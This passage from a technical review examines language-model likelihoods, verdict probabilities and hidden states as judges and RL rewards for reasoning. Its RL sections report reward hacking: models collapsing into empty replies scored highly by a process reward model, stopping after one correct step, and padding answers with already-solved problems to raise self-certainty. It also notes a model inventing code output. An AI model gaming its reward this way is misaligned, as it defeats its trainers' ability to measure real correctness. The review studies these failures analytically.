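The identity holds for any two language models whose probabilities add up to 1, provided the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything the other does. It therefore doesn't guarantee good step rewards, which depend on whether training has made r(y) track correctness. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested it by best-of-N on MATH-500, using solutions generated by three models and scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. The table averages the results over the three generating models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

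| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities, untrained | 45.8 |
| The same model after DPO on outcome labels | 50.4 |
| PRM trained by the Math-Shepherd method on the same problems | 47.8 |
| SkyworkRM-Llama3.1-8B | 46.8 |
| Best of six published reward models | 49.1 |

The untrained likelihoods scored within about a point of three published outcome reward models and slightly ahead of the official Math-Shepherd PRM, which scored 45.6. Training on outcome labels added 4.6 points. Most of that gain came from solutions by the weakest generator, Mistral-7B, where training raised best-of-64 accuracy from 18.4 to 28.8. With solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose only from 71.0 to 72.2.

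Yuan and colleagues report that majority voting beat a version of their PRM trained with a cross-entropy loss, which averaged 48.4, so it probably beat the untrained likelihoods too. The DPO training that made the model a better judge also reduced the share of MATH-500 problems it solved itself from 45.2 to 25.8 percent.

Leaving the reference model out of both training and scoring barely changed the result, which was 50.3. On RM-Bench, however, leaving it out of scoring lowered the Tülu models' scores by 6 to 14 points. The reference model may matter less in best-of-N because all the candidates come from the same model and therefore differ less in style and length.

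### Likelihoods and hidden states on multiple-choice questions

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares untrained likelihoods with trained readouts of the same frozen base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model reads a question followed by one candidate answer, and the judge must score the correct candidate above the others. The likelihood judge scores each candidate from the log-probabilities of its tokens.

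The simplest trained readout is a linear probe, a classifier that takes the hidden state at one layer. The paper's own detector combines how the hidden states change from layer to layer, which of 128 learned regions the final token's state falls into, and the states' directions at six layers. Each readout was trained on up to 10,000 questions from one multiple-choice benchmark, then tested on all the benchmarks.

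| Test set | Likelihood | Linear probe | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 55.1 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
| FACTOR-wiki | 57.9 | 30.0 | 51.9 |
| FACTOR-news | 72.3 | 31.2 | 58.2 |
| FACTOR-expert | 74.6 | 55.5 | 69.5 |
| VitaminC | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.1 |

The reasoning averages include the benchmark that each readout trained on. Without that benchmark, the probe averages 57.2 and the detector 71.8, while the likelihood judge scores 55.3 on the same tests. Even with thousands of labels, an ordinary probe was hardly better than the likelihood on benchmarks it had not trained on. The full detector was much better, so the model contains information about these answers that their likelihoods don't reflect.

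The order reverses on the three FACTOR sets, where the wrong options are copies of a correct passage with one fact changed. The likelihood beat the detector by 6.0, 14.1 and 5.1 points. The 5.1-point lead, on FACTOR-expert, is uncertain because that set has only 236 questions. The detector narrowly beat the likelihood on VitaminC, where the task is to judge whether a claim agrees with a piece of evidence.

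The paper computed the likelihood as the total log-probability of the answer, as the mean per token, and as the total divided by the number of characters. These methods can rank answers differently. If one answer has 2 tokens, 10 characters and a total of −3.0, and another has 4 tokens, 14 characters and a total of −4.4, the first scores higher on the total and per character, but the second scores higher per token. The table uses the mean per token because the total favours short answers. The likelihood kept its lead on FACTOR under all three methods, so answer length probably doesn't explain that lead. The paper doesn't give reasoning results for the other two methods, so one of them might score higher than 55.1.

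The reversal probably comes from how much wording the candidates share. When only one fact is changed, the candidates are nearly identical, so any difference in likelihood comes from that fact and what follows it. Answers to a science question share few words, so a correct but rare phrase can get a lower likelihood than a wrong but common one. HellaSwag fits this explanation fairly well. It is the reasoning benchmark most like ordinary text completion, and the likelihood scored 79.0 on it, slightly above the 76.5 average for detectors trained on other benchmarks. The endogenous reward showed the same pattern on RM-Bench, where it was strong on chat responses with planted errors and weak on math solutions with naturally occurring errors.

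These "reasoning" benchmarks mostly test school science and common sense through short answers. They contain no worked solutions, so results on them don't show whether a hidden-state readout would have the same advantage over likelihood on a long proof.

### When the model is asked for a verdict

That comparison used the probability of the answer's own words as the likelihood. The gap can be much smaller when the likelihood is the probability of a verdict, such as "YES". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. For each model, they compared the AUC of a linear probe with the AUC of the difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits. The AUC is the chance that a valid conclusion scores above an invalid one.

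The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of which had invalid conclusions. Its logits still ranked the conclusions well, with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. With 8 billion parameters, the logits reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989. The small model was mostly miscalibrated, as its logits put "YES" ahead every time, but by a wider margin for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off, which takes some labelled examples, raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

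This test was easy in one respect, because 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions reversed the meaning of the correct one. On a harder task, following directions on a grid, the logits scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70 for short paths, but both were close to chance for long paths.

Probes can look better than they are when a test mixes easy and hard questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that after only eight tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC more than 0.21 above the 0.59 achieved by next-token entropy and text length together. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a similar baseline but added features of the question. After 48 tokens, log-probabilities alone had an AUC of 0.530, log-probabilities with the question features 0.681, and hidden states 0.683. Much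 of the hidden states' advantage over log-probabilities alone may therefore have come from information about how hard the question was, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. The second paper does report some remaining signal between such answers.

### CLUE: labelled examples without gradient training

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges solutions from the model's hidden states without training a classifier in the usual sense. For each solution, it subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct solutions and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones. It classifies a new solution as correct if its difference is closer to the first average than to the second.

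The paper's published version is titled *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, but the model needs those 20,000 labels to serve as a judge. CLUE is "training-free" in that it doesn't update any parameters by gradient descent, while a likelihood judge doesn't need the labels either.

Liang and colleagues had three models write 64 solutions to each problem and then took a majority vote among the 16 that CLUE ranked highest. They compared this with voting over all 64 and with DeepConf, the confidence filter from Fu and colleagues.

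| Model | Test | Majority voting | DeepConf | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| | GPQA | 44.4 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| | GPQA | 56.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| | GPQA | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

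CLUE never did worse than the confidence filter, and its advantage was largest for the smallest model. With DeepSeek-8B the two performed almost equally, so token probabilities seem to trail by less in stronger models, as they did in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 13.3-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to four problems.

CLUE also classified single solutions as right or wrong, and its accuracy should be compared with that of a judge that always gives the same verdict. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, CLUE was right 80.9 percent of the time, far above the 55 percent that rejecting everything would score. For Polaris-4B it was right 81.1 percent of the time, but 79.2 percent of that model's solutions were correct, so accepting everything would have done nearly as well. On a wider set of questions from fields such as law and finance, CLUE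 scored 60.4 percent for Nemotron-1.5B, compared with 54.0 percent for GPT-4o. About 68 percent of those solutions were apparently wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored higher than either.

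## Training a model on its own likelihoods

A judge that ranks finished solutions only has to be right about the solutions it happens to receive. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model changes in response to its scores, and so produces more and more of whatever the judge overrates. In GRPO, which several of the experiments below use, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. If their scores are u₁ to u_G, the advantage of solution i is

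$$A_i=\frac{u_i-\text{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\text{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

Each update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Because the advantage is relative to the group, at least one solution is still reinforced in a group of eight wrong solutions.

A flaw in a judge that hardly affects its results on a ranking benchmark can affect most of a model's responses after training. Suppose a judge scores empty replies one point above everything else, and the model writes an empty reply once in 10,000 attempts. Few benchmarks would include an empty reply. But if training maximises the score minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, empty replies become about 22,000 times as probable relative to the others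 and make up 69 percent of all replies. The experiments below use weights of 0.01 or less, though their scores are on different scales.

### A frozen copy as the judge

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on MATH problems. A frozen copy of the model computed the endogenous reward of each solution.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
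|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.0 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
| After | 20.4 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |

Accuracy rose on all five sets, although the gain on AIME was less than half a problem out of 30. Li and colleagues interpret the result as confirming their theorem on compounding errors, but they don't measure whether errors compound less after training.

Tidier output could explain a good part of the gain. The one problem they publish with solutions from before and after training is to find the smallest positive a for which all the roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 are real. Before training, the model correctly reduced this to a⁴ − 8a³ + 18a² − 27 ≥ 0, which leads to the right answer, 3. It then wrote Python programs to finish the solution, made up their output, and ended with a message about a function-call limit instead of an answer. After training, it factored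 the polynomial and gave 3 without any code. The untrained model had already done most of the mathematics, so training that only discouraged code might have fixed this solution.

The reward formula also suggests that style matters. Its discount puts almost all the weight on the first 100 tokens, so the reward is very unlikely to have taught the model to avoid algebra mistakes late in a solution. It can change how a solution begins, and a different opening may lead the model to write out an argument instead of a program.

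Li and colleagues report no control runs. One control could reward any solution that ends in a boxed answer and contains no code, which would measure the effect of formatting. Another could assign rewards at random, which would show the effect of the training procedure itself. Results from other papers suggest that the model could already do much better. Karan and Du got 69.0 percent on MATH500 from the untrained model by lowering the temperature, above the 67.4 percent that Li and colleagues got after training. Gadetsky and colleagues reached 80.1 percent by training the same model with a reward for correct final answers. The prompts and sampling settings differ, so these gaps are approximate.

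### A process reward model trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as a reward. They had trained uPRM on a language model's verdict probabilities instead of labels. They compared it with sPRM, its counterpart trained on human step labels, and with a ground-truth reward for the right final answer. With either PRM, a solution's reward is roughly its lowest step score. Each setting had three training runs of 532 updates on the harder MATH problems. The table averages accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. An asterisk marks a figure taken from the last usable checkpoints because at least one run collapsed.

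| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| uPRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| uPRM, plus ground truth on 10% of the data | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |
| sPRM | collapsed | collapsed | 45.8* |
| sPRM, plus ground truth on 10% of the data | 47.2* | collapsed | 46.5* |

uPRM has a higher average than the ground-truth reward on all three models. Its lead on Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to be noise, but the 4-point lead on the 1.5B model probably isn't. Most of that lead may come from scoring individual steps, since sPRM with some ground truth was already 3.3 points ahead of ground truth alone before it collapsed. The training settings also came from a framework designed for PRM rewards, and might not be the best ones for a ground-truth reward. In addition, uPRM contains the knowledge of a 14-billion-parameter model, nearly ten times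 the size of the smallest model it trained. Gadetsky and colleagues don't test the untrained verdict probability as a reward, so this is evidence for a method of training PRMs without labels, not for likelihoods used directly.

sPRM and uPRM differ more in stability. With sPRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and the 1.5B model after several hundred. Both began to write empty or nearly empty replies, which sPRM scored at about 0.65. Adding the ground-truth reward didn't prevent this, and one run of the 1.5B model collapsed earlier with it than without it. With uPRM, both mathematics models finished training without any sign of exploiting the reward.

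The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, did learn to exploit uPRM. After about 100 updates, it began to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3. uPRM scored this reply 0.99. A process reward model checks the steps it is given, so it does not directly penalise a solution for lacking the remaining steps. Stopping early also leaves fewer steps that could lower the minimum.

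To find out why uPRM resisted empty replies, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM with ordinary supervised learning on labels that uPRM had generated. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this PRM too, by putting an entire solution into a single long step, but it didn't produce empty replies. This suggests that the protection came from uPRM's labels and not from its unusual training procedure. The single-step exploit is much less harmful than empty replies, since the published example still reaches the right answer.

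### Rewarding self-certainty

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained base models without a separate judge. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. In each update, the model wrote seven solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A solution scored higher the more peaked the model's predictions were across it. The table compares self-certainty with two other rewards, agreement with the known answer and agreement with the most common answer in the group.

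| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
| | Known answer | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| | Self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| | Known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| | Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
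| | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |

In mathematics, training with self-certainty as the reward came within two to four points of training with known answers. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer, which also needs no labels, did better than self-certainty on the 3B model, just as majority voting usually beats confidence scores when choosing among samples. Self-certainty was clearly ahead on the 3B model's programming tests, which differ from the MATH problems it trained on.

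The 1.5B model's rise from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K can't be mainly a gain in arithmetic because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the base model handled the chat format badly and wrote repetitive nonsense. MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, is a useful check because they tested it in its original format instead of the chat format. Self-certainty raised accuracy on it by only 1.3 points for the 1.5B model and 0.2 for the 3B model. The range of subjects might have limited any gain, but the known-answer reward raised the 3B model's score by 2.6 points.

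The 3B model improved at mathematics very early in training. After ten updates, it scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training. The 1.5B model took longer to improve and scored only 15.2 on GSM8K after ten updates.

### Early gains, then decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed this kind of training for longer. They used almost the same setup with three rewards: self-certainty, low entropy and length-normalised log-probability. On most base models, accuracy rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below its starting level. Some runs collapsed, with a sudden drop in response length. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

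Their most informative result separates correctness from formatting on MATH500. A solution earns credit only if its answer is correct and in the required format.

| Qwen2.5-3B | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| After 20 updates | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| After 40 updates | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 updates, the model got credit for 28 more problems but answered two fewer correctly, so the whole improvement was in formatting. Over the next 20 updates, the number of right answers fell by 28. The paper's text gives 235 right answers after 40 updates, but its categories add up to 261, and it appears to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.

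Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards push the model's predictions towards certainty. As with power sampling, this sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answers are right.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model's starting entropy determines whether training helps. They blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or less hardly improved. However, adding more of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, so the low-entropy blends may have improved less because they had less formatting left to fix.

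They attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a more detailed argument, became less frequent during training. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency more than halved within 40 updates. Their frequency also fell in the instruction-tuned version, which never had the early gain, so the loss of these words doesn't by itself explain the rise and fall.

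Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its extensive mathematical training. If a model's most probable answers are usually right, making it more certain of them does less damage. Li and colleagues trained a larger model from the same Qwen2.5-Math family, so their gain might not carry over to a general model.

### A fixed score or a moving one

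Zhao and colleagues tested whether the scorer should change during training. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the scorer, the model learned to exploit the score at around the 100th update. It answered the question, then appended another problem that it had already solved. Predictable text raises the average score. For example, adding text with a self-certainty of 20 to an equally long answer with a self-certainty of 15 raises the average to 17.5. Responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current model computed its own score, training remained stable.

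Li and colleagues also keep their scorer frozen, but their reward is less vulnerable to this trick because text after the first hundred tokens adds almost nothing to it. They report scores only for the start and end of training, so we don't know how the scores changed in between.

When the scorer is updated along with the model, there is no fixed target to exploit, but there is also no fixed standard, because the scorer becomes more certain as the model does. The decline in *No Free Lunch* occurred with rewards computed from the current model, so updating the scorer isn't enough to prevent it. Zhao and colleagues report that a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model works best, and that self-certainty also helps Llama, OLMo and larger Qwen models. In their tests, random rewards and entropy minimisation led to collapse, as did optimising self-certainty directly as a loss instead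 of using it to compare sampled solutions.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on such internal rewards. They conclude that these rewards can sharpen what a model already knows but generally can't do better than rewards based on correctness, and that they tend to lead to reward exploitation or a loss of diversity. Researchers are still looking for better internal signals. For example, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, base theirs on the size of a gradient.

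### The likelihood of a known answer

Another family of rewards uses the probability of a reference answer. The model writes its reasoning z, the training program inserts the reference answer a* after it, and the reward is p(a* | x, z). Answer confidence instead uses the answer the model itself reached. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the right number is 6, answer confidence can be high, but the probability of "6" will usually be low. Using a reference answer therefore removes the main weakness of answer confidence, but it requires a labelled answer for every problem.

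Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree because it replaces the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree gives the same expected reward as checking a sampled answer, but the training signal is less noisy. For example, if the model would write the reference answer 30 percent of the time after a given chain of reasoning, a verifier would return 1 in 30 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree would return 0.3 every time.

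VeriFree was used to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8 to 67.2 percent with VeriFree, compared with 65.9 when a trained language model, the verifier, checked the answers instead. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 with VeriFree and 63.0 with the verifier, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 and 47.0. So VeriFree matches a trained verifier, at least when the reference answers are short. Those in the training data all had fewer than seven tokens.

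*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier's scores as labels to train a model's probability for one chosen token. The probability is measured immediately after the solution ends, without first asking the model a question about it. Before training, this probability is tiny and almost the same for every problem and solution, so it gives practically no information about whether the solution is correct. After training, it tracks the verifier's scores and can be used to rank new solutions with almost no extra computation.

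### Probability and log-probability on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several reference-answer rewards on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short answers that a program can check. Each cell below shows accuracy when the model always writes its most probable token, followed by accuracy when it samples at a temperature of 1.

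| Model and dataset | Before | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 / 10.8 | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 / 16.6 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 / 5.2 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

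All three rewards work about equally well when the model writes its most probable answer. With ordinary sampling, the log-probability reward does 7 to 13 points worse than the right-or-wrong reward. This is because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the log-probability reward by 9.2 but barely changes the probability reward. The model therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

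The answers in the other two datasets are long mathematical proofs (NuminaProof) and long replies to general instructions (Alpaca). Plain probability fails as a reward for these answers because the probability of an exact long text is close to zero whatever reasoning precedes it. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.50 has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.51, the answer becomes 52 times as probable, but the reward is still practically zero. The log-probability, however, rises by 4.0, which is large enough to learn from.

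The next table gives the perplexity of the reference answers, where lower is better. Ordinary fine-tuning trains directly on the answers, without reasoning. The last column gives the average number of reasoning tokens before and after training with log-probability.

| Model and dataset | Before | Probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
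| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting they tested. Their results are slightly more favorable to mean token probability, which averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, than this conclusion suggests. Its perplexity was within 0.03 of log-probability's on all four long-answer tests, and its accuracy on short answers was comparable when the model always chose the most probable token.

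Success on long answers also means less than success on short ones. The log-probability reward only matches fine-tuning there, and it does so by removing nearly all the reasoning; even the few tokens left include formatting. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, which would push the model towards writing less. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the results worse. Perplexity is also very close to what the reward optimises, and nobody checked whether the trained models write better proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a related reward did beat fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

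## Whether the ability comes from language modelling itself

Li and colleagues attribute all of a likelihood judge's ability to next-token prediction. They write that a powerful generalist reward model is "already latently present within any LLM" trained this way. If they are right, anyone with a good language model also has a good judge in every subject, without collecting any labels. Base models should then be able to judge before any post-training, and should improve with more pretraining. The ability should also extend beyond mathematics, and the scores should track correctness, not just how ordinary a text looks.

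The claim is harder to test because the same theory supports two scores that can disagree about the same solution. Li and colleagues point out that the verdict probability is a special case of their reward. If the prompt contains the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", then "Yes" is a one-token response, and its log-probability is the sequence log-probability.

### Most of the judges had post-training

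| Study | Use of the likelihoods | Model that supplied them | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RM-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Post-trained |
| Du and colleagues | RewardMATH | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B to 72B | Post-trained |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Post-trained |
| Kang and colleagues | Choosing among samples | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained |
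| Yuan and colleagues | Choosing among samples | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* | Multiple-choice questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B | Base |

On all three main benchmarks, the judge was a post-trained model. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, and Du and colleagues report that this model was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The proof covers models trained by next-token prediction, so it doesn't strictly apply to this judge. The base models in the table mostly supplied rewards for their own training, where better formatting can be mistaken for better judgement.

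*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares base and Instruct judges directly. In this October 2026 paper, each judge rated texts on 24 written criteria through the log-probability of its first answer token, and AUC measures how well the ratings together predict preferences. The Instruct version of a Gemma model scored 0.10 higher than the base version on peer review, 0.06 higher on public comments about proposed regulations and 0.07 higher on creative writing. For a Llama pair, the gains were 0.06, 0.05 and zero. No judge scored above 0.694 on peer review, so the Gemma base model can't have scored much above 0.59 there. Guessing would score 0.50, so post-training at least doubled the Gemma judge's lead over guessing on peer review.

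Post-training also helps when the model is then trained as an ordinary reward model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different starting models on the same mix of preference data. Those that started from Llama 8B Base did worse than those from any of its post-trained descendants, and the Qwen 7B models showed the same trend. Post-training evidently gave the models something useful for judging that the preference data didn't provide.

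One result points in the other direction. When Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B search for solutions using its own log-probabilities, the base version gained much more on MATH500 than the Instruct version. The base model started 12 points lower, so it had more to gain, but its likelihoods clearly contained some useful information without post-training.

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities a poorer guide to how often it is right. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented worse calibration after instruction tuning, and that a 2024 study found the tuning pushed label probabilities towards the extremes. This need not hurt a judge that only ranks solutions, since two solutions that move from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.98 and 0.99 keep their order. But the shift makes near-ties more common and invalidates any fixed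 cut-off.

### Does judging improve with pretraining?

Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between models' ability to solve problems and their ability to judge solutions, but this comes from only eight models, all in the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.97, and even that range assumes the models are independent, though they come from only two families.

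A more precise correlation still wouldn't show where the ability comes from. The models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training, and all three can affect both solving and judging. Du and colleagues credit post-training with part of the ability. They suggest that further fine-tuning helped their judge so little because it may have eroded evaluation skill that the Instruct model gained from alignment training. Two rounds of their CRew-DPO post-training also made the model a much better judge but hardly any better at solving problems.

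Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, avoid this problem by using base models in their main experiments. A model writes 128 answers to each problem and then judges every one of them, with four worked examples in the prompt to show it the task. The researchers discard the answers with low scores and measure how much more accurate the remaining ones are. They call the improvement the generation-verification gap. Because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve, they also define a relative gap. If a(x) is the accuracy on problem x before filtering and a′(x) is the accuracy afterwards, then

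$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[a'(x)-a(x)\big],\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{rel}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{a'(x)-a(x)}{1-a(x)}\right]$$

An improvement from 50 to 60 percent and one from 90 to 92 percent both give a relative gap of 0.2, since each removes a fifth of the errors.

When the models wrote out their reasons and then a mark from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The results were very different for the verdict probability, which here is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect". The table shows the plain gap in percentage points for the Qwen-1.5 base models on GSM8K. Song and colleagues kept the top fifth of answers to each problem when using the verdict probability, and answers marked 8 or higher when using the written mark.

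| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, verdict probability | Gap, written mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.31 | −1.42 | −0.01 |
| 1.8B | 32.81 | 2.70 | 0.95 |
| 4B | 50.21 | 4.63 | 2.14 |
| 7B | 53.17 | 7.42 | 1.84 |
| 14B | 63.87 | −5.61 | 1.69 |
| 32B | 70.25 | −1.98 | 1.84 |
| 72B | 74.55 | 4.75 | 2.47 |

The verdict probability often removed more errors than the written mark, but at 14 and 32 billion parameters it made the answers worse. The scaling result therefore holds for written marks, not for verdict probabilities. Even for written marks, part of the trend arises because the larger model started with fewer errors. The 7B and 32B models both gained 1.84 points, which is about 4 percent of the 7B model's errors and 6 percent of the 32B model's.

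Song and colleagues have better evidence that verdict probabilities improve with scale, from an experiment in which one model judged another's answers. With the same model writing the answers, larger base models in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judged them better, whether by written marks or verdict probabilities. None of these models had post-training, so the result supports the claim that pretraining improves a likelihood judge. It doesn't separate the effect of more text from that of more parameters, because models in one family differ mainly in size.

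The trend was much less reliable after post-training. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap did not grow with size among the Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct models. It did grow among the Llama-2-Chat models, but there were only three of them. They had expected noisier results, partly because some developers already train their models on answers filtered by the models themselves, which may use up the available gain. This unreliability is another reason not to treat Du and colleagues' comparison as evidence of a pretraining effect.

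### Subjects other than mathematics

A generalist judge should also work on questions of fact, but the base models could hardly judge their own factual answers. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41.5 percent correctly, and filtering its answers by its verdict probability changed this by less than half a percentage point. Song and colleagues argue that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A model can correct a wrong sum by recomputing it, but rereading its guess at a date it never learned doesn't help.

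Song and colleagues also tried Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the same 72B model raised its accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent by checking its answers in writing. The Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. They suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. If so, a model learns to judge partly subject by subject, which is a weaker claim than Li and colleagues make.

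Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested base models with between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters on 28,683 pairs of responses covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a response that met every requirement on a list, then one of similar length that broke one to five of them. GPT-4.1 checked both. The base models' accuracy at picking the better response predicted how well their post-trained versions performed on related tasks. The correlation was 0.91 on AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions.

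The base model Qwen3-4B did better on the pairs than the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B. This predicted that it would also do better after reinforcement learning, and the prediction was surprising enough to be a real test. It proved correct, which suggests that base models differ in something relevant to judging, and that post-training builds on it. The correlation alone doesn't show that any of these models judges well, since weak judges can still be ranked in the right order.

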